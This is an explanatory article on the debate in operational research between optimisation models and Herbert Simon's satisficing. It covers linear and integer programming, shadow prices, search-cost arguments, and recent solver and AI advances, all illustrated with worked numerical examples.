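# Optimising or satisficing: the dispute over mathematical optimisation in messy real-world decisions

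## What an optimisation model is, and what satisficing means

Operational research (OR), known in America as operations research, uses models and analysis to help organisations make decisions. Typical questions are how much stock a shop should hold, which crew should fly which aircraft, and how a factory should divide its machine time among its products. The field began in Britain around the start of the Second World War. People now use its methods in transport, manufacturing, energy, finance and health care, often under newer names such as analytics.

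In the memoir *Operational Research in Seven Decades*, Dyson, a former president of the OR Society (the British professional body), defines operational research (OR) broadly as modelling, experiment and reasoning used to support decisions, and adds that the models are usually quantitative. Many of them are optimisation models, which are mathematical descriptions of a decision from which a computer can work out the best course of action. Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues (2023) give optimisation a central place among the field's methods in *Operational Research*, an encyclopaedic survey. They judge that airlines, railways and online retailers could not operate at their present scale without optimisation and the large-scale data analysis that goes with it.

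Critics, some of them eminent in the field, have long objected that real decisions often lack the numbers that optimisation needs. The data may be missing, unreliable or disputed by the people concerned. These critics argue that it is often wiser to look for an acceptable answer, move in small steps, or first agree on what the problem is. Following the dispute requires knowing what an optimisation model contains, which a very small example can show.

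### A model with two products

A workshop makes two products and has 100 hours of labour and 150 units of material for the coming week. Each item takes one hour of labour. An item of the first product uses two units of material and earns a profit of 50, while an item of the second uses one unit and earns 40. How many of each should the workshop make?

Textbooks call this a product-mix problem. The names below for its parts come from McGraw Hill's *Glossary for Chapter 1*, which accompanies Hillier and Lieberman's widely used operations research textbook.

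| Part of the model | In the workshop |
| --- | --- |
| Decision variables (the quantities to choose) | x units of the first product, y units of the second |
| Objective function (what to maximise or minimise) | maximise 50x + 40y |
| Constraints (the limits on the choice) | x + y ≤ 100 (hours); 2x + y ≤ 150 (material); x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 |
| Parameters (the fixed numbers) | the two profits, the two supplies, and the hours and material that a unit of each product takes |

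A plan is feasible if it meets every constraint. Making 60 of the first product and 40 of the second would earn 4,600 but take 160 units of material, so it is not feasible. The optimal plan is the feasible plan with the highest profit.

The model is a linear program because every expression in it is a sum of fixed multiples of x and y, and this makes the optimum easy to find. On a graph with x along one axis and y along the other, each constraint is a straight line with the permitted plans on one side, and the feasible plans fill a four-sided figure. All plans that earn a given profit, say 3,000, also lie on a straight line. As the profit rises, this line moves outwards, parallel to itself. It last touches the figure either at a corner or along a whole side, if that side is parallel to the line. Either way it touches a corner, so checking the corners is enough to find an optimal plan.

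Corners lie where two boundary lines cross. The four boundaries of this model cross at six points. Two of these are not feasible, because making 100 units of the first product alone would need 200 units of material, and making 150 of the second alone would need 150 hours. Of the other four, only the point where the workshop uses all its hours and material takes algebra to find. There, x + y = 100 and 2x + y = 150. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives x = 50, so y = 50.

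| Plan | Hours used | Material used | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x = 0, y = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 75, y = 0 | 75 | 150 | 3,750 |
| x = 50, y = 50 | 100 | 150 | 4,500 |
| x = 0, y = 100 | 100 | 100 | 4,000 |

The best plan is to make 50 of each, for a profit of 4,500. Making only the product with the higher profit per unit earns less than making only the other, because the material runs out sooner.

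A second way to confirm the answer needs no graph. Multiplying the hours constraint by 30 and the material constraint by 10, then adding the two, gives 50x + 40y ≤ 3,000 + 1,500. The left-hand side is the profit, so no feasible plan can earn more than 4,500. One plan earns exactly that, so it is optimal. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, and solving the dual means finding the multipliers that give the lowest such upper limit. When OR specialists say a plan is proven optimal, they mean they have a proof that no feasible plan beats it.

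Checking every corner is impractical for larger models, because 50 variables and 50 constraints give about 10²⁹ crossings. In 1947 the American mathematician George Dantzig devised a practical alternative, the simplex method. It starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one until no neighbouring corner is better. In the workshop example, it could start at zero production, move to 75 of the first product, then to 50 of each, and stop.

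Real models have the same parts as the workshop's, but many more of them. In the 1960s Dyson worked for the glass maker Pilkington, which had to cut about a hundred sizes of car windscreen from about four sizes of stock sheet. Each variable was the number of times to use one possible cutting pattern. The constraints were the quantities ordered, and the objective was to use as little glass as possible. There were many thousands of patterns, too many for the computers of the day, so the analysts started with a few workable ones. They then repeatedly solved a small side problem to find another pattern that would improve the plan, and stopped when there were none left.

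Even then, the linear program left out a problem in the warehouse. If the patterns for one order came at scattered times, half-finished orders piled up and blocked the floor. Pilkington's analysts ended up with a procedure that produced the patterns in a convenient sequence but did not guarantee the least waste.

### What "optimal" refers to

Somebody had to supply the eight numbers in the workshop's model: two profits, two supplies, and four figures for the hours and material that each product takes. The profit of 50 depends on a selling price and on how the accountant allocates the rent. The figure of 100 hours holds only if nobody falls ill. The two units of material per product presumably came from a measurement, which may or may not have included scrap. A linear program treats all eight numbers as known constants, an assumption that textbooks call certainty. Hillier and Lieberman (2015),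 in *Overview of the Operations Research Modeling Approach*, note that such a value is commonly an estimate, and that its exact size becomes known only after the organisation has acted.

The form of the model also assumes that the hundredth unit sells at the same profit as the first, and that making one product does not slow down work on the other. And someone chose to maximise the week's profit rather than, say, steady employment or a regular customer's goodwill, a choice that no measurement could have settled.

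Calling a plan "optimal" therefore means only that, in the model, no feasible plan does better given these eight numbers, this form and this objective. Hillier and Lieberman tell students this, and advise them to judge an OR study by whether it guides action better than the other available means. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon made the same qualification in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), which described one branch of management science as simplifying a problem until "the optimum (in the simplified world!)" is computable. Both sides of the dispute accept this qualification. They disagree about how far the simplified world can stand in for the real one, and about what to do when it cannot.

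### Satisficing on the same example

To satisfice is to accept an option that meets a set standard, whether or not it is the best. Both the word and the usual account of the procedure come from Simon. The decision maker forms an idea of how good an option ought to be, looks at options as they turn up, and takes the first that is good enough. Psychologists call the standard an aspiration level. It can change with experience, rising when good options are plentiful and falling when they are scarce.

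Suppose the owner of the workshop wants a profit of at least 4,000. Last week's plan was 40 of each product, which earned only 3,600. The foreman suggests making ten more of the second product. That plan, 40 and 50, earns exactly 4,000 and is feasible, since it takes 90 hours and 130 units of material. The owner accepts it and stops looking. If the foreman had first suggested 20 and 80, the owner would have accepted that plan instead and earned 4,200. A satisficer's result therefore depends on the order in which the options come up as well as on the target.

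Counting only whole units, the workshop has 4,501 feasible plans. Of these, 459 earn 4,000 or more and would have been good enough, while exactly one earns 4,500. The owner gives up to 500 of profit but can settle on any of the 459 plans instead of having to find a particular one. She also doesn't have to write down every constraint, as long as she can tell whether the plan she is considering will work. She still needs to know what that plan would earn, which she can calculate from the same two profit figures or find out by running it for a week.

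The owner might also have set a target that was too high, such as 4,600, which no feasible plan earns. She could not know this without solving the model, so she would search for a while, fail, and lower the target.

Managers often set several targets. Hillier and Lieberman describe organisations that set a minimum level of performance in each of several areas, perhaps based on past results or competitors' performance, and then adopt a plan that meets them all. The workshop's managers might want a profit of 4,000 and at least 60 units of the second product, to keep a customer supplied. The plan of 20 and 80 meets both targets, so they don't have to decide how much profit they would give up to keep the customer.

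Reference works in OR tend to present satisficing as a concession. *Satisficing* (Gass and Harris, 2001), an entry in an encyclopaedia of the field, describes it as a compromise people make because they cannot take in all the complexities of a problem or because they lack a method for finding the optimum. Simon, by contrast, regarded both a satisfactory answer to a realistic model and an optimal answer to a simplified one as satisficing, and thought neither was better in general.

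Satisficing is easily confused with several related ideas. One is near-optimal approximation, which aims for the best result but accepts a small shortfall. For example, a program with a tolerance of two per cent could stop at any workshop plan that earns 4,410, once it has shown that no plan can earn more than 4,500. The owner's threshold of 4,000 does not depend on the optimum, and would be the same whether the best possible profit were 4,050 or 9,000.

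Incrementalism means making policy by small changes from the present state and correcting each step based on its results. An incrementalist would go from 40 and 40 to 42 and 40, look at the week's accounts, and then carry on or turn back, perhaps with no target.

Problem structuring starts earlier, when the people involved do not agree on what the question is. The owner may want profit, the staff shorter hours and the neighbours less noise. A problem structuring method (PSM) helps them build a shared, mostly non-numerical picture of the situation, usually in a discussion workshop, before anyone tries to maximise anything. Practitioners call this soft OR, and call solving mathematical models hard OR.

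### A short chronology

- Late 1930s to 1945. British scientists study how to get the most out of early radar, and then turn to other military operations. *Principles and Applications of Operations Research*, a University of Pittsburgh introduction, credits an Air Ministry official, A. P. Rowe, with the first recorded use of the field's name. The practice spreads to the United States during the war.
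- 1945 to the 1970s. Industry takes up OR, with manufacturing and mining among the early users and transport gaining most from the 1960s on. British practitioners found the OR Club in 1948, which later becomes the OR Society.
- 1978 and 1979. Russell Ackoff, an American pioneer of civilian OR, gives two lectures at the OR Society's conference in York, attacking what the field has become and proposing a different practice. The first appears in print in February 1979 as *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (1979), and the second follows the same year.
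- 1983 to 1986. The OR Society sets up a Commission on the Future Practice of Operational Research to find out what practitioners actually do. According to Pidd (2001), in *The futures of OR*, a presidential address to the Society, the Commission left it to practitioners to say what counted as OR, and gathered its evidence through a survey, structured discussions and larger meetings. The *Journal of the Operational Research Society* (1986) carries the report, by Jonathan Rosenhead and G. H. Mitchell, in its November issue.
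- 1989. Rosenhead publishes *Rational Analysis for a Problematic World*, a book that sets out the main problem structuring methods side by side.

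## The case for optimising

The workshop owner can settle for a profit of 4,000 without writing down a model, but practitioners of optimisation would advise her to write one even if she then keeps the foreman's plan of 40 and 50. Her judgement already depends on the numbers the model would contain, because in accepting the plan she assumes that there will be enough hours and material and that all 50 of the second product will sell. Writing these assumptions down lets other people correct them. The foreman, for example, could point out that the workshop loses eight hours every Friday to cleaning.

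Brown and Rosenthal (2008) turn this into a working rule in *Optimization Tradecraft*. Both taught at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, and their advice comes from hundreds of jobs for business and government. They want every model to come with the mathematics, a plain summary of the problem, and a description in ordinary words of each variable and constraint. The description must state and justify the simplifications, such as planning by the month or allowing fractions of a unit. They suggest having a non-analyst read the summary aloud and then explain it back.

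### Shadow prices

Solving the model also shows what each scarce resource is worth. A resource's shadow price is how much the maximum profit would rise with one more unit of it. With 101 hours instead of 100, the workshop's best plan becomes 49 of the first product and 52 of the second, which earns 4,530 instead of 4,500, so an hour is worth 30. With 151 units of material and 100 hours, the best plan is 51 and 49, which earns 4,510, so a unit of material is worth 10. These values are the multipliers used to prove that no plan could earn more than 4,500. Solving the dual of a linear program usually yields its shadow prices, but if several sets of multipliers give the same lowest limit, a given set may not match the shadow prices.

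The owner can use these prices for decisions that the original model did not cover. Overtime is worth paying for if it costs less than 30 an hour on top of any wage already in the profit figures. A third product that takes two hours and one unit of material would use resources worth 70, so it must earn more than 70 to be worth making.

The prices can also be used to calculate how much profit any other plan gives up. One item of the first product uses an hour and two units of material, worth 30 + 20 = 50, and one item of the second uses resources worth 30 + 10 = 40. In both cases this equals the item's profit, so a plan falls short of 4,500 by the value of the hours and material it leaves unused.

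| Plan (first, second) | Unused hours | Unused material | Value left unused | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 and 50 | 10 | 20 | 300 + 200 = 500 | 4,000 |
| 20 and 80 | 0 | 30 | 300 | 4,200 |
| 75 and 0 | 25 | 0 | 750 | 3,750 |
| 40 and 60 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 4,400 |

The foreman's plan gives up 500, and idle labour accounts for 300 of that. The last row shows the best plan that supplies the customer who wants at least 60 of the second product. Supplying that customer costs the managers 100 a week, and they may well decide that the customer is worth it. By setting separate targets, they could avoid asking what the customer costs them.

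A shadow price holds only within a range, and only if nothing else changes. An hour is worth 30 while the workshop has between 75 and 150 hours, and a unit of material is worth 10 while it has between 100 and 200 units. Suppose the hours rise to 140 in the same week as the material falls to 110. Each change is inside its range, and the profit calculated from the shadow prices is 4,500 + 1,200 − 400 = 5,300. But the most the workshop can actually make is 4,400, by producing 110 of the second product and none of the first. Brown and Rosenthal call the textbook use of these prices "bunk" because in practice many inputs change together. They advise solving the model again with the new inputs.

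In some large problems nobody can find the optimum, but a solver can still prove a limit on how good any plan could be. Brown and Rosenthal consider this limit as important as the best plan. A rule of thumb may well beat the client's current plan, but without a limit nobody knows how much more there was to gain. A limit can also show which of two options is better before anyone has found the best plan for either. If one warehouse layout has a plan that earns 4.4 million, and no plan for another layout can earn more than 4.3 million, the first layout is better.

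Brown and Rosenthal think it right to publish a plan together with a limit on how far it could be from the best, but warn that rivals may use the limit against it. In one competition, rivals who had no limit to report wrote to the client that "these guys admit their solutions may not be right", though their own plan might have been just as far from the best, or further.

### A rota for baggage handlers

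Critics charge that OR specialists forget that a benchmark measured inside a model is only as good as the model. In *The "OR Crisis", 25 Years Later*, Bouyssou answers them with the example of a large airport that has to decide how many baggage handlers should work each shift.

The analyst starts with a load curve, an estimate of how many handlers the day's flights will need in each ten-minute period. Over 24 hours that makes 144 figures. Next comes a list of the shifts that the law and the collective agreements permit, with their breaks. Bouyssou's example has 21 possible shifts of eight hours each. Write xₕ for the number of people on shift h, Cₜ for the number needed in period t, and let aₕₜ be 1 if someone on shift h is available in period t and 0 if not. The model is then:

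- minimise Σₕ xₕ, the total number of handlers
- subject to Σₕ aₕₜxₕ ≥ Cₜ for every period t
- with every xₕ a whole number, zero or more.

The rostering problem is an integer program because the number of people on each shift must be a whole number. In a small example with invented figures, the airport needs 10 handlers from 5:00 to 9:00, 4 from 9:00 to 13:00, 8 from 13:00 to 17:00 and 3 from 17:00 to 21:00. Three eight-hour shifts are possible, starting at 5:00, 9:00 and 13:00. No shift covers both the early peak and the afternoon one, so the airport needs at least 10 + 8 = 18 people. It can meet its needs with 18 by putting 10 on the first shift, none on the second and 8 on the third, or by putting 10, 5 and 3 on them. There are six such optimal rotas, and the model gives no basis for choosing among them, but the handlers will have a preference, since they may dislike working until 21:00.

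All six rotas leave at least six people idle in the late morning. A split shift, from 5:00 to 9:00 and again from 13:00 to 17:00, would cut the total from 18 to 13. The airport now has a good reason to find out whether the ban on split shifts comes from the law, a union agreement or just habit.

Bouyssou asks this question and many others about the full-size rota too. How does the airport draw up its rotas now, and how often does it revise them? Who gets which shift, and do they bid for it or does seniority decide? How can the planners turn a one-day rota into a monthly one that is fair to everybody? What happens when handlers fall ill or aircraft arrive late? The load curve comes from rules, such as how many handlers to assign to a given type of aircraft from a given origin. In setting those rules, somebody in management has chosen between good service and low cost, perhaps without noticing.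 Bouyssou would also ask why the airport wants the study now, since it may be preparing to renegotiate the collective agreement.

Bouyssou thinks it would make no sense to obsess over the optimum with such poor data and so many disruptions. The model is useful because it gives people an unambiguous language, shows them what is possible, and directs their attention to what matters. He says he knows few OR specialists who would put its solution straight into effect.

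That is his impression, and he offers no survey to support it. He also admits that OR has never worked out a doctrine for the stage between solution and action, and leaves it to common sense and experience. His defence therefore applies to analysts who ask the questions but not, as he notes, to software that makes decisions in real time.

### Weak tools

Even if good analysts worked like this, many organisations lost interest in OR in the 1970s. Bouyssou doubts that there was a real crisis, but he favours an explanation from Éric Jacquet-Lagrèze, who wrote in 2002 about fifteen years of OR at the French software company Eurodecision. On this account, OR disappointed its clients because its tools were too weak. Analysts may have been obsessed with optima, but they could not compute good solutions to industrial problems. This mattered most in delivery routing and staff rostering, where experienced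 planners had skills that nobody had written down, and the models often could not come close to what they did by hand.

Bouyssou describes how weak the tools were. In 1954, staff at the French electricity company EDF solved linear programs with four variables by hand. By 1957 they could handle 69, but only by posting the data to Dantzig. Companies had almost no databases. Analysts typically took away a ready-made problem and returned with a final report. Bouyssou links this habit to the lack of computing power, which ruled out trying successive versions with the client.

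Bouyssou observes that solvers (the programs that find the optimum) improved vastly in the 1990s and that OR spread into airlines, mobile telephony, banking and other fields. This fits the weak-tools explanation, since better solvers should have made matters worse if the pursuit of optima had been the real trouble. But computers and company data also improved in those years, so the spread of OR does not show that the solvers were responsible.

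The problems that defeated the early analysts mostly involve whole numbers, as the rota does. A mixed-integer linear program is a linear model in which some or all variables must be whole numbers. A solver first solves the model without that requirement. If the answer puts 10.5 people on the early shift, the solver tries two new versions of the model, one with at most 10 people and one with at least 11, and keeps splitting in this way. No whole-number plan within a version can be better than that version's answer, so the solver can discard any version whose answer is no better than a whole-number plan it has already found. The number of versions can still grow very quickly, so modern solvers limit it by simplifying the model first, adding constraints that exclude fractional answers, and finding good plans early.

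In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues measured the improvement by running solvers from the start and end of that period on the same modern computer. For each test problem that both generations could solve within a day, they compared the speed of the fastest solver from each. They estimated the effect of hardware by running old software on an old and a new machine.

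| Average speed-up, about 2001 to 2020 | Linear programs | Mixed-integer programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better algorithms | 9 times | 50 times |
| Faster hardware | 20 times | 20 times |
| Both together | 180 times | 1,000 times |

These averages leave out the largest gain, which is in problems the old solvers could not solve. No old solver could solve 149 of the 240 mixed-integer problems in a standard test library, MIPLIB 2017, within a day on the modern computer. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds. Koch and colleagues reported these newly solvable problems separately because the speed-up for the same library could come out as 37-fold or as more than 8,000-fold, depending on the time limit and the penalty for unsolved problems. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), puts the total gain since the early 2000s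 at between a thousandfold and a millionfold.

One of the comparison's four authors works for a company that sells a solver, and the four acknowledge that developers tune their products to the test libraries. In *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Alibaba, which also makes a solver, say they think this tuning can even make a solver slower on other problems. They advise companies to test solvers on their own problems. They also report that methods designed for graphics processors now outperform traditional ones on some extremely large linear programs, at lower precision, but have so far helped much less with mixed-integer programs.

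In 2026 general-purpose AI models began to do some of this work. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, tested language models on three classes of problem, including stock and queue control. In the harder test, a model saw only a description of the problem and rough ranges for the numbers, and had to write an algorithm before seeing any case. From a single untuned prompt, the strongest model produced algorithms that matched or beat the best existing method on almost every case.

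In November Dmitry Rybin, a researcher at AutoKernel, gave five open problems from MIPLIB to an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges*, the agent proved solutions to three of them optimal in 11 to 34 minutes, including a vehicle-routing problem with 393,800 variables. For a fourth, momentum3, which Koch and colleagues had listed as unsolved, it found a better solution and a tighter bound on the optimal value but did not prove the solution optimal. It made no progress on the fifth.

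The same month, OpenAI answered two old theoretical questions about linear programming, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* It found an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the data have. It also proved that in some models even the shortest route between two corners along the edges of the feasible region is extremely long, so the textbook simplex method cannot be guaranteed to be fast. Huiberts sees little practical relevance in the second result, because working simplex programs use many tricks that the textbook version lacks. The simplex method is still one of the most widely used tools for logistics decisions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025).

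### Tradecraft

Speed changes how an analyst can work with a client. Brown and Rosenthal expect to answer a question while the client still remembers asking it, and much of their advice depends on solving the model repeatedly.

They begin by putting limits on every decision, partly to catch bad data. An analyst might ask how many cars a company could build with all the steel the world made this year. If the model's figures imply 2.1 cars, or 10 trillion, something is wrong with them.

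When a client has several goals, Brown and Rosenthal first find the best result for one goal alone and then require, say, 90 per cent of it while they pursue the next. For the workshop, 90 per cent of the maximum profit is 4,050, an aspiration level that the owner knows she can reach. If she requires at least that much profit, she can make up to 95 of the second product, plus five of the first.

They also distrust rigid constraints. A limit of 150 units of material implies that no profit could justify obtaining one more, when the owner could telephone another supplier. So they let the plan exceed the limit at an extra cost. If emergency material costs an extra 15 a unit, the shadow price of material cannot rise above 15, and the plan shows when buying more is worthwhile.

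A small change in the data can also change the optimal plan sharply. If the first product earned 41 instead of 50, the best plan would still be to make 50 of each. At 39, it would be to make 100 of the second product and none of the first. A price change of 2 would change half the week's production, although keeping the old plan would cost only 50 out of 4,000. Clients lose faith in a model that does this. Brown and Rosenthal therefore feed the last published plan back into the model and limit how far the new plan can differ from it, for instance by allowing the use of a resource to change by no more than 2 per cent. They also look for plans that work acceptably in several possible futures, which is the aim of robust optimisation, a more formal method.

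*Design & Implementation of Optimization-Based Decision Support Systems*, a textbook chapter, adds that when a model conflicts with the real world, the analyst should trust the real world. It gives the example of the economist Fischer Black. According to his pricing formula, one company's warrants (rights to buy its shares) were a bargain, so he and others bought them. A takeover offer then sharply reduced the warrants' value, and Black concluded that the low price had reflected something missing from the formula.

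The chapter also describes a scheduling system that raised production by about 15 per cent in one shoe factory but never came into regular use in a second. The first factory already had a printed schedule, and the system only put better numbers in it. The second had worked informally and would have had to adopt a new kind of report as well as a new way of scheduling.

### What the case takes for granted

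All this advice assumes that someone can set the penalty for breaking a constraint and decide whether 90 per cent of the maximum profit is enough. Brown and Rosenthal call this person the sponsor. If the airport's managers and the handlers' union both had to approve the rota, there would be no single sponsor to decide how much an evening at home is worth.

The case for optimising also depends on an objective that the decision-maker will stand by. An analyst can move goals between the objective and the constraints and show the trade-offs in each version, but only once people have said what the goals are. Baek's results apply to well-specified problems, where someone has already stated the goals.

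Optimising also needs usable data. Checks like the one with the steel catch absurd figures, but they will miss a load curve that is 10 per cent too low. People can also be unreliable sources. In an example from the textbook chapter, an airline vice-president assured a visitor that the company never overbooked its flights, although its operating staff used a sophisticated overbooking system every day. The chapter advises asking, before building any model, whether the input data exist and whether an experiment would be easier. One fast-food chain built a detailed model to predict the effect of a second drive-up window. A competitor tested the idea faster by standing an employee in the lane with a hand-held terminal.

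The largest of these assumptions is that OR's central models, which describe a choice by one decision-maker, can be useful in organisations, where many people have some freedom to pursue their own aims. Bouyssou openly calls this a bet. He thinks the many applications of these models suggest that the bet is reasonable, but he also finds it somewhat naive.

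## The case for satisficing

Herbert Simon's case begins with a decision for which nobody had the numbers an optimisation model needs. In 1934 and 1935 he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board ran jointly with the city's public works department. Simon recalled in his Nobel lecture that the heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on what the playgrounds were for, and neither seemed to be trying to take over the other's territory. Yet they argued continually about how to divide spending between upkeep and staff to supervise the children's play.

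According to Simon's economics books, the two officials should shift money from one use to the other until the last dollar brought the same benefit in both. They could not do this, because nobody had measured what an extra dollar achieved in either use. Their own rough ideas of the benefit also conflicted. The public works official thought of a playground as a green space in a grey city, while the recreation official thought of it as a place where children could play together with adult help.

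Simon came to believe that such situations are everywhere. To choose the best option as the textbooks describe, people must know every option, work out the consequences of each, be sure how much they will value those consequences, and compare them all on one scale. Simon argued that people fail to meet these requirements mainly because they do not know all the options, cannot foresee outside events, and cannot calculate the consequences. He called rational choice within these limits bounded rationality.

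### Search and aspiration levels

In two papers, published in 1955 and 1956, Simon proposed a mechanism for how people choose without being all-knowing. People who have no list of options must search for them, so a theory of choice needs a rule for when to stop searching. Simon's rule is to stop at the first option that reaches the aspiration level, as the workshop owner did when she accepted the foreman's plan. He took the idea of aspiration levels from Kurt Lewin and other psychologists, who had found that people raise and lower their standards with experience.

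Satisficing relies heavily on this adjustment. An owner who starts by asking for an impossible 4,600 can lower her target, and if she keeps finding plans that easily earn 4,000, she may ask for 4,200 next month. Her target comes to reflect what the workshop can earn, although she has never estimated that directly. Simon thought this process might eventually lead to the same choices as optimising with the cost of search included.

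Organisations also make decisions manageable by replacing a broad goal with a narrower, observable one, such as fewer late deliveries, and by dividing the work among specialists. According to the Lindau Nobel Mediatheque's summary of one of Simon's talks, economists had traditionally treated a firm as a single all-knowing entrepreneur. Simon saw it as a group of cooperating people, each with a limited capacity for rational action.

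The drawback of narrower goals is that people start to see every problem in terms of their own. In 1958 Simon and a colleague, Dearborn, studied how executives had interpreted the same teaching case about a company in difficulty. The sales and accounting executives thought its main problem was sales, and the manufacturing executives thought it was internal organisation.

### Two routes to a usable answer

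Simon also built optimisation models. With Holt, Modigliani and Muth, he worked on the problem of a factory whose orders rise and fall. The factory can keep its output and workforce steady only if it holds stock to absorb the changes. Finding the best balance in general took far more computation than was practical, so they assumed that every cost was quadratic, meaning it grew with the square of some quantity, such as the change in output.

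A one-week version of the problem shows why this helps. Suppose the workshop made 80 units last week and expects orders for about 100 this week. Let x be this week's output and D the actual orders, and let the cost be (x − 80)² + (x − D)². The first term is the cost of changing the output, and the second is the cost of being left with unsold stock or unfilled orders. If the average of D is 100, the expected cost is:

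(x − 80)² + (x − 100)² + the variance of D

The variance, which measures how widely orders vary, does not depend on x, so it cannot affect the choice. The best output is 90, halfway between 80 and 100. The owner needs only a single forecast and can do the sum in her head. Without the quadratic assumption, she would generally need a probability for every possible level of orders.

The assumption is false in most workshops. Under it, ten unsold items are as bad as ten disappointed customers. If disappointing customers is worse, the owner should make more than 90, and how many more depends on how widely orders vary. So 90, though optimal in the simplified model, is at best good enough in the real world.

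Analysts can instead keep more real-world detail in the model and look only for a satisfactory answer. Analysts at the glass maker Pilkington switched to this approach when they gave up the guarantee of least waste for a procedure that produced cutting patterns in a convenient sequence.

On Simon's account, much of what OR specialists call optimisation is a form of satisficing. An analyst who leaves half-finished orders out of a model so that a computer can solve it has accepted a model that seems good enough. The solver can prove that no plan in that model is better, but nobody has proved that another simplification would not have led to a better plan. Brown and Rosenthal's rule that analysts must justify their simplifications in words therefore makes sense, because the choice of a model is a judgement that colleagues can challenge.

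Simon did not object to solving such models. He even cited some agreement among observers that formal reordering rules had significantly cut American firms' average stocks. But Muth, one of his co-workers, drew a very different lesson from the factory model. In 1961 he proposed that economists had been assuming too little rationality, and that people's expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. This became the theory of rational expectations, which has greatly influenced economics. Simon replied that the decision rule maximises profit only if the costs really are quadratic, a condition Muth himself had pointed out.

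### Rational choices and rational procedures

Simon distinguished two meanings of "rational". A choice is substantively rational if it is the best one for the person's goals in the circumstances, however they reached it. It is procedurally rational if they reached it in a sensible way, given what they knew and could work out.

In chess, the rules and the position on the board are enough in principle to identify a best move, but a player cannot work it out during a game. The player can use advice on procedure, such as which moves to consider and when to stop looking. Simon cited research on chess players, doctors making diagnoses and investors choosing shares. All three groups used rules of thumb to pick out promising possibilities, examined a tiny fraction of the total, and stopped when they had found something satisfactory.

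If procedures matter, two people with the same goals and facts may reasonably choose differently. An economist then cannot predict a choice from the situation alone, and Simon thought this was one reason many economists disliked his theory.

Much of Simon's evidence concerns how people decide, which does not show that they decide well. He argued that if people are as rational as their information and computing power allow, good advice will resemble what they already do. But his own lecture gives reasons to doubt that they always are. He cited experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people gave far too little weight to prior knowledge in some circumstances and hardly responded to new evidence in others. A shortcut may be a sensible way to save effort or simply a mistake, and only comparing results can show which. Simon also conceded that researchers had collected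 many case studies of decisions in firms but did not know how to test the theory formally with them.

### The search-cost objection

Many economists think a satisficer is just an optimiser who takes the cost of searching into account. George Stigler gave the best-known version of this view in 1961, using the example of someone buying a second-hand car. The buyer should keep looking for as long as another look is worth more than it costs.

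Suppose the workshop owner wants to sell an old lathe. Each advertisement costs 2 and brings one offer, which she must accept or lose. Offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. She decides to accept the first offer of at least t.

The chance that an offer reaches t is (100 − t)/100, so she needs 100/(100 − t) advertisements on average. The offer she accepts will on average lie halfway between t and 100. Her expected net gain is therefore:

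(100 + t)/2 − 200/(100 − t)

| Threshold t | Advertisements, on average | Price, on average | Expected net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 70 | 3.3 | 85 | 78.3 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

The best threshold is 80. Suppose she holds an offer of t and could keep it while she looked once more. The next offer would be higher with probability (100 − t)/100, and then by (100 − t)/2 on average, so another look would gain her (100 − t)²/200 on average. At t = 80 this equals 2, the cost of the advertisement, so looking again is worthwhile only below 80.

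The owner looks like a satisficer because she takes the first offer that is good enough, but she sets her threshold by calculating which one maximises her expected gain. Simon accepted the mathematics and had published the same equivalence in his 1956 paper, using the sale of a house as the example. But he complained that Stigler had "poured the search theory back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization".

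He objected that the seller can calculate the threshold of 80 only if she knows how likely each offer is. If her estimates are wrong and nobody will pay more than 70 for such an old lathe, she will refuse every offer and go on paying for advertisements for ever.

A satisficer who also starts at 80, but lowers her standard by 5 after each offer she refuses, will sell. The next table compares expected net gains when offers are spread evenly over three ranges.

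| Actual range of offers | Best threshold, if she knows the range | Threshold fixed at 80 | Threshold falling from 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 70 | 53.3 | never sells | 44.3 |
| 0 to 100 | 80 | 80 | 77.1 |
| 0 to 200 | 171.7 | 136.7 | 135.2 |

The falling threshold costs her about 3 if her original belief was right, and protects her if it was too optimistic. It doesn't help if she was too pessimistic. She then sells the lathe for far less than she could have got, and may never find out. Because she has only one lathe to sell, she can't use what she learns from the sale to raise her aspirations for the next one.

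After ten offers below 70, a good optimiser would revise her estimate of the range. To do this optimally, she must first list the ranges she thinks possible, give each a probability, and work out how every possible run of offers would change those probabilities. That is feasible for a lathe, but it requires still more knowledge and calculation from someone who was already short of both. Simon made this objection to the economics of search in general, arguing that the decision maker now also has to compute the costs and benefits of computing more accurately.

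His objection, taken further, leads to a regress. The owner could spend an evening with old sales records to improve her threshold. Whether the evening is worth it depends on how much the threshold would improve. Estimating that also takes time, and she would have to decide whether that time was worth spending. At some point she must stop without having calculated that stopping there is best.

The regress is a weaker objection to optimising than it may seem. The amounts at stake usually shrink from one step to the next, so stopping after the first or second rarely makes much difference. A company that sells thousands of lathes can also spread the cost of one careful analysis over all of them. Satisficers face the same regress if they ask which aspiration level is best, and they escape it by taking the level from experience. The argument shows that nobody can optimise everything, including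 the deliberation itself, but it gives no reason to stop after five minutes rather than five days.

The economist Charles Manski tried to work out when and how to satisfice without using probabilities. His decision maker minimises the greatest possible regret, where regret is the shortfall from what the best choice would have brought. *When and How to Satisfice*, which reports an experiment on this theory, found support for the theory's propositions about how people satisfice but not for those about when they do. Manski's rule is still a form of optimisation, since it minimises the greatest possible regret, but it needs less information than Stigler's.

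Satisficing can also be treated as optimising in a purely formal sense. If every acceptable plan scores 1 and every other plan scores 0, the satisficer maximises the score. But this scoring does not help in finding an acceptable plan.

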